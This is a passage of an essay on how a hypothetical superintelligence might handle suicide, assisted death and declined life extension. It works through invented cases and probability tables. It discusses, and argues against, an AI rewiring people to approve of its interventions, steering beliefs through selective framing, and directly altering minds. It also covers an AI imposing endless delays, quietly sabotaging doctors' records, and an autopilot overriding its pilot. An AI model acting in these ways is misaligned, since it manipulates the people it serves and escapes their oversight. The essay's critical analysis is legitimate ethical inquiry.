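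Later judgments are also lopsided evidence, because people the system stops can thank it or complain, while those it leaves alone often die and can do neither. If designers rewarded the system for later approval, they would therefore be training it to intervene. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition has a related problem, since what a woman would want if she knew more could depend on which facts the system told her first and how it presented them.

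The people with stimulated pleasure centres in Williams's novel would presumably approve of their condition if they could be made to answer. Williams writes that machines might rewire people to be happy with an unchanging existence, but he doubts whether such people would still be human, or even alive. If approval were enough to justify an intervention, a superintelligence could most easily justify any intervention by rewiring everyone to be happy with it.

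A superintelligence should offer a suicidal woman good arguments for living, since it would be cruel to withhold one just because it might persuade her. But it could give only reasons she can check, tell her what it is trying to do, and stop when she asks. It could also leave most of the talking to her family and friends, who can plead as hard as they like because their powers of persuasion are limited. Independent reviewers could read the conversations and judge whether the same techniques would have persuaded her of something false.

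*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to bring her actions into line with her deeper goals, from cases in which somebody else sets those goals for her. A woman who has recovered from two severe depressions could authorise the system to argue with her much more forcefully if she becomes depressed again. Her later gratitude would still be weak evidence that this was right, but the system could rely instead on the permission she gave before it persuaded her of anything.

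### If nothing escaped its control

A superintelligence that ran a country's homes, transport and medical care could make them so safe that hardly anyone died by accident. Hardly anyone could die on purpose either, even if the designers had never thought about suicide. The reader who wanted people to rely on their own efforts assumed that they would still have some room to act, but such a system might not leave them any.

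In such a country, refusing to help someone die would have the same effect as stopping her. Even if the system never restrained her, it would have built everything around her. It would also decide how much freedom "her own efforts" gave her, much as Prime Intellect decides which dangerous contracts to allow. The forum writer's right for machines would also become meaningless, since the average adult human would have very little ability left to match.

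Designers could deliberately leave some parts of life outside the system's control, but this would lead to more accidents. It would be very hard to defend this choice if a thousand people a year died in preventable accidents so that a much smaller number could keep an option they rarely used. It would be better for the system to refuse to take part itself but not obstruct human doctors or associations that lawfully help people. The German court reasoned similarly when it held that people must have a realistic way to use the right, although nobody in particular has to assist them.

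A superintelligence can refuse to help with an assisted death without preventing it only if the system can't quietly undermine the doctors. If it controls their supplies and records, it can prevent the death by losing a form. People who want to keep refusal and prevention separate would therefore have to audit what the system fails to do as well as what it does.

### A delay that never ends

Most people accept a short delay, but a superintelligence could always find a reason for another one. Hanna, the retired teacher in the earlier example, had reason to try a move that might bring six good years, as long as its chance of success was better than one in seven. If success would bring N good years, the break-even chance is 1/(N + 1), which is about one in a thousand for a thousand good years.

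Suppose that every January the system offers Hanna a new one-year treatment with a 0.2% chance of giving her a thousand good years. If each good year counts as +1 and each bad one as −1, the treatment is worth 0.002 × 1,000 − 0.998 × 1, or about one good year. By this calculation she should accept each January until a treatment works. But 82% of people who followed this advice would still be suffering after a hundred years, and 37% after five hundred.

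The arithmetic is correct and the average result is good. But most people would end up spending a century in misery while a few had very large successes, and a person could reasonably refuse that gamble. Brandt's test counts her own preferences, including how much risk she is willing to take. Many people turn down bets with a positive average value when they would almost certainly lose, and we don't usually call them irrational.

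Researchers have seen a milder version of this problem in autopilots. When they trained an autopilot to keep a human pilot's options open and gave that aim too much weight, it tended to hover and work against the pilot's attempts to land. A system that kept every future open for Hanna would likewise prevent her from ever carrying out her decision, even though nobody had formally rejected it.

A legitimate delay should have an end date and a specific purpose, such as finding out whether a new treatment works for the person. The system should renew it only if something has changed. A better treatment could always come along, so that possibility can't justify renewing the delay year after year.

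### Whether declining more life is suicide

Suppose medicine can keep people healthy with one treatment every ten years. Rosa is 140 and in excellent health. She declines the next treatment because she thinks her life has been long enough, and her doctor expects her to age normally and die in about 30 years.

Rosa is refusing treatment, and she may not be aiming at death. She might find a finite life more meaningful. But the distinction between refusing treatment and acting to stop it depends on how engineers design the treatment. If tiny machines repaired her body all the time, she would have to switch them off to age. Her reasons and the result would be the same, so a rule that let her refuse treatment but not switch off the machines would base her freedom to age on the engineers' design.

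Whether we call Rosa's refusal suicide therefore doesn't settle much. A system that never allowed suicide and counted her refusal as suicide would have to treat her by force every ten years for as long as it could. Prime Intellect would presumably do so, because its First Law makes no exception for ageing. Habdank's AI would offer her the treatment and accept her answer. The second policy is much better, partly because Rosa has decades to change her mind, which most decisions to let life end don't allow. If she feels differently in 2 or 20 years, she can have the treatment then.

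The stakes are higher than in refusals today, since Rosa might be giving up a thousand years. That justifies checking that she isn't depressed or being pressured by someone who wants her house. It doesn't show that she is wrong, because a thousand unwanted years would also be a much greater burden than ten.

A cure for ageing would change some people's wishes. Martin, the healthy German who doesn't want to be old, might be delighted to stay 66. But Edward Brongersma was tired of life, and a younger body might only have prolonged the life he was tired of. Williams doubts that people could enjoy an endless life without losing something, and suggests gradual forgetting or a periodic reset. Some people might prefer that to dying. But if the system forced a complete reset on Rosa, it would keep her body alive while erasing most of what made her who she was.

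Even a superintelligence would have to obey the laws of physics, so nobody would live forever. The dispute is over who decides when a person has lived long enough.

### A wish that has lasted two years

Leila, another invented person, is 51. Two years ago her marriage ended and the restaurant she had run for most of her adult life closed. She became depressed, and treatment lifted the depression, but she still wants to die and calmly tells her sister and her doctor so. A superintelligence predicts that if it stops her, there is a 95% chance she will be glad within three years. The forecast assumes that the superintelligence helps her openly and never tampers with her feelings. When Leila hears this, she says that the woman who will be glad has nothing to do with her.

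A system that never allows suicide would stop her, and would do the same if the forecast were 5%. If the rule instead depends on her circumstances, somebody has to decide whether losing her marriage and her restaurant is reason enough to allow it. It almost certainly isn't, since she is healthy and the system can help with money, work and company.

A rule based only on Leila's wish is harder to apply. Two years is long compared with any waiting period in current law. But she hasn't yet had the help that a superintelligence could give, so nobody knows whether her wish would survive it. And if there is a 95% chance that the wish will disappear, it seems odd to call it settled. But if the system only has to predict that a wish will eventually change, it can disqualify almost anyone who might live for a thousand years. A fairer test would be whether the wish is likely to survive a limited period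 of good help, without hidden influence.

The table shows what each rule would let the system do before it stands aside, if it ever does.

| Response | Never allow suicide | Allow it in bad circumstances | Allow a settled wish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offering help | Always | Always | Always |
| Persuading | For as long as she lives | For as long as she doesn't qualify | Openly, until she asks it to stop |
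| Delaying | Without limit | Until her circumstances qualify | For a fixed period |
| Restraining | Whenever she is about to act | Whenever she is about to act and doesn't qualify | Only in an acute crisis or during that period |
| Changing her mind directly | The rule doesn't exclude it | The rule doesn't exclude it | Never, because it would ruin the test |

The system should first offer Leila help, which is easy to justify under every rule. She might want help to cook again or to live near her sister. The system should also tell her about people in similar situations, including some who were never glad that they stayed alive.

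A further delay is also reasonable because, given the forecast, everyone can learn something from waiting. Suppose that 95 of 100 people like Leila would eventually be glad and the other five never would. Suppose also that every six months, half of those among the 95 who have not yet changed their minds do so.

| Wait | People who still want to die | Share of them who would later be glad |
| --- | --- | --- |
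| None | 100 | 95% |
| 6 months | about 53 | about 90% |
| 12 months | about 29 | about 83% |
| 24 months | about 11 | about 54% |
| 36 months | about 6 | about 23% |

If Leila still wants to die after three years of real help, the forecast for her should fall from 95% to about 23%. A system that kept using 95% would be ignoring what it had learned from her. Updating the forecast is the best protection against endless delay, because each failed wait weakens the case for the next one. The table doesn't give a stopping point, but on these figures six months is clearly too short, and waiting three years would avoid nearly all the mistakes.

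Restraint is much harder to defend over three years than over one night. If Leila is about to act in the middle of a terrible night, the system can hold her back until the crisis has passed, as a stranger on a bridge would. Locking her up for three years would probably destroy the work and friendships on which the forecast depends. If the system had enough control to block any attempt without confining her, the restraint would be far less painful, but somebody should still have to justify it again at fixed intervals.

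Altering her mind directly so that she wanted to live would be quick and perhaps painless. A system that could never let her die might prefer this, since the alternative could be centuries of frustration. But it couldn't then defend its choice by saying that she was glad to be alive, because it would have caused that gladness itself.

It would be much better if the system had asked Leila in advance what to do if she ever wanted to die. At 45, when she was happy, she might have told it to hold her back for up to three years, or to leave her alone after a month. Following either instruction would respect her more than guessing would. She might not have foreseen how she would feel at 51, so the system should invite her to reconsider the instruction every few years.

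### What each side has to accept

Anyone who wants the system to stop every suicide has to accept that five of the 100 people like Leila will never be glad it stopped them, and that it will hold them for as long as it can keep them alive. If that seems too cruel, the system could alter their minds, but then it's unclear whether the people it saved are still the same people. Supporters of this rule also have to trust that its designers defined suicide correctly, so that the system doesn't force treatment on people like Rosa. They can reply that a prohibition, unlike death, is reversible, but that's true only if people can still change the rule, and Lawrence couldn't.

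Anyone who would let Leila die today has to accept a 95% chance that she would have been glad to live. Human doctors can say they didn't know, but the system could not. Although appealing to her sovereignty doesn't make the loss smaller, it means holding that she is entitled to decide even when her decision is very probably a mistake by the standards she would later have. Habdank says that an AI shouldn't intervene for a speculative distant benefit, but a well-tested forecast of 95% within three years is neither speculative nor very distant.

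Waiting for a settled wish to die would reduce both mistaken deaths and unwanted years of life, but it wouldn't eliminate either. On the figures in the table, if the system stopped intervening after three years, one or two of the six people who still wanted to die would have changed their minds later. The other four or five would have lived three more years that they didn't want. A longer wait would save some of the first group but prolong the unwanted lives of the second, and even perfect forecasts couldn't tell us how many unwanted years would be as bad as one mistaken death.
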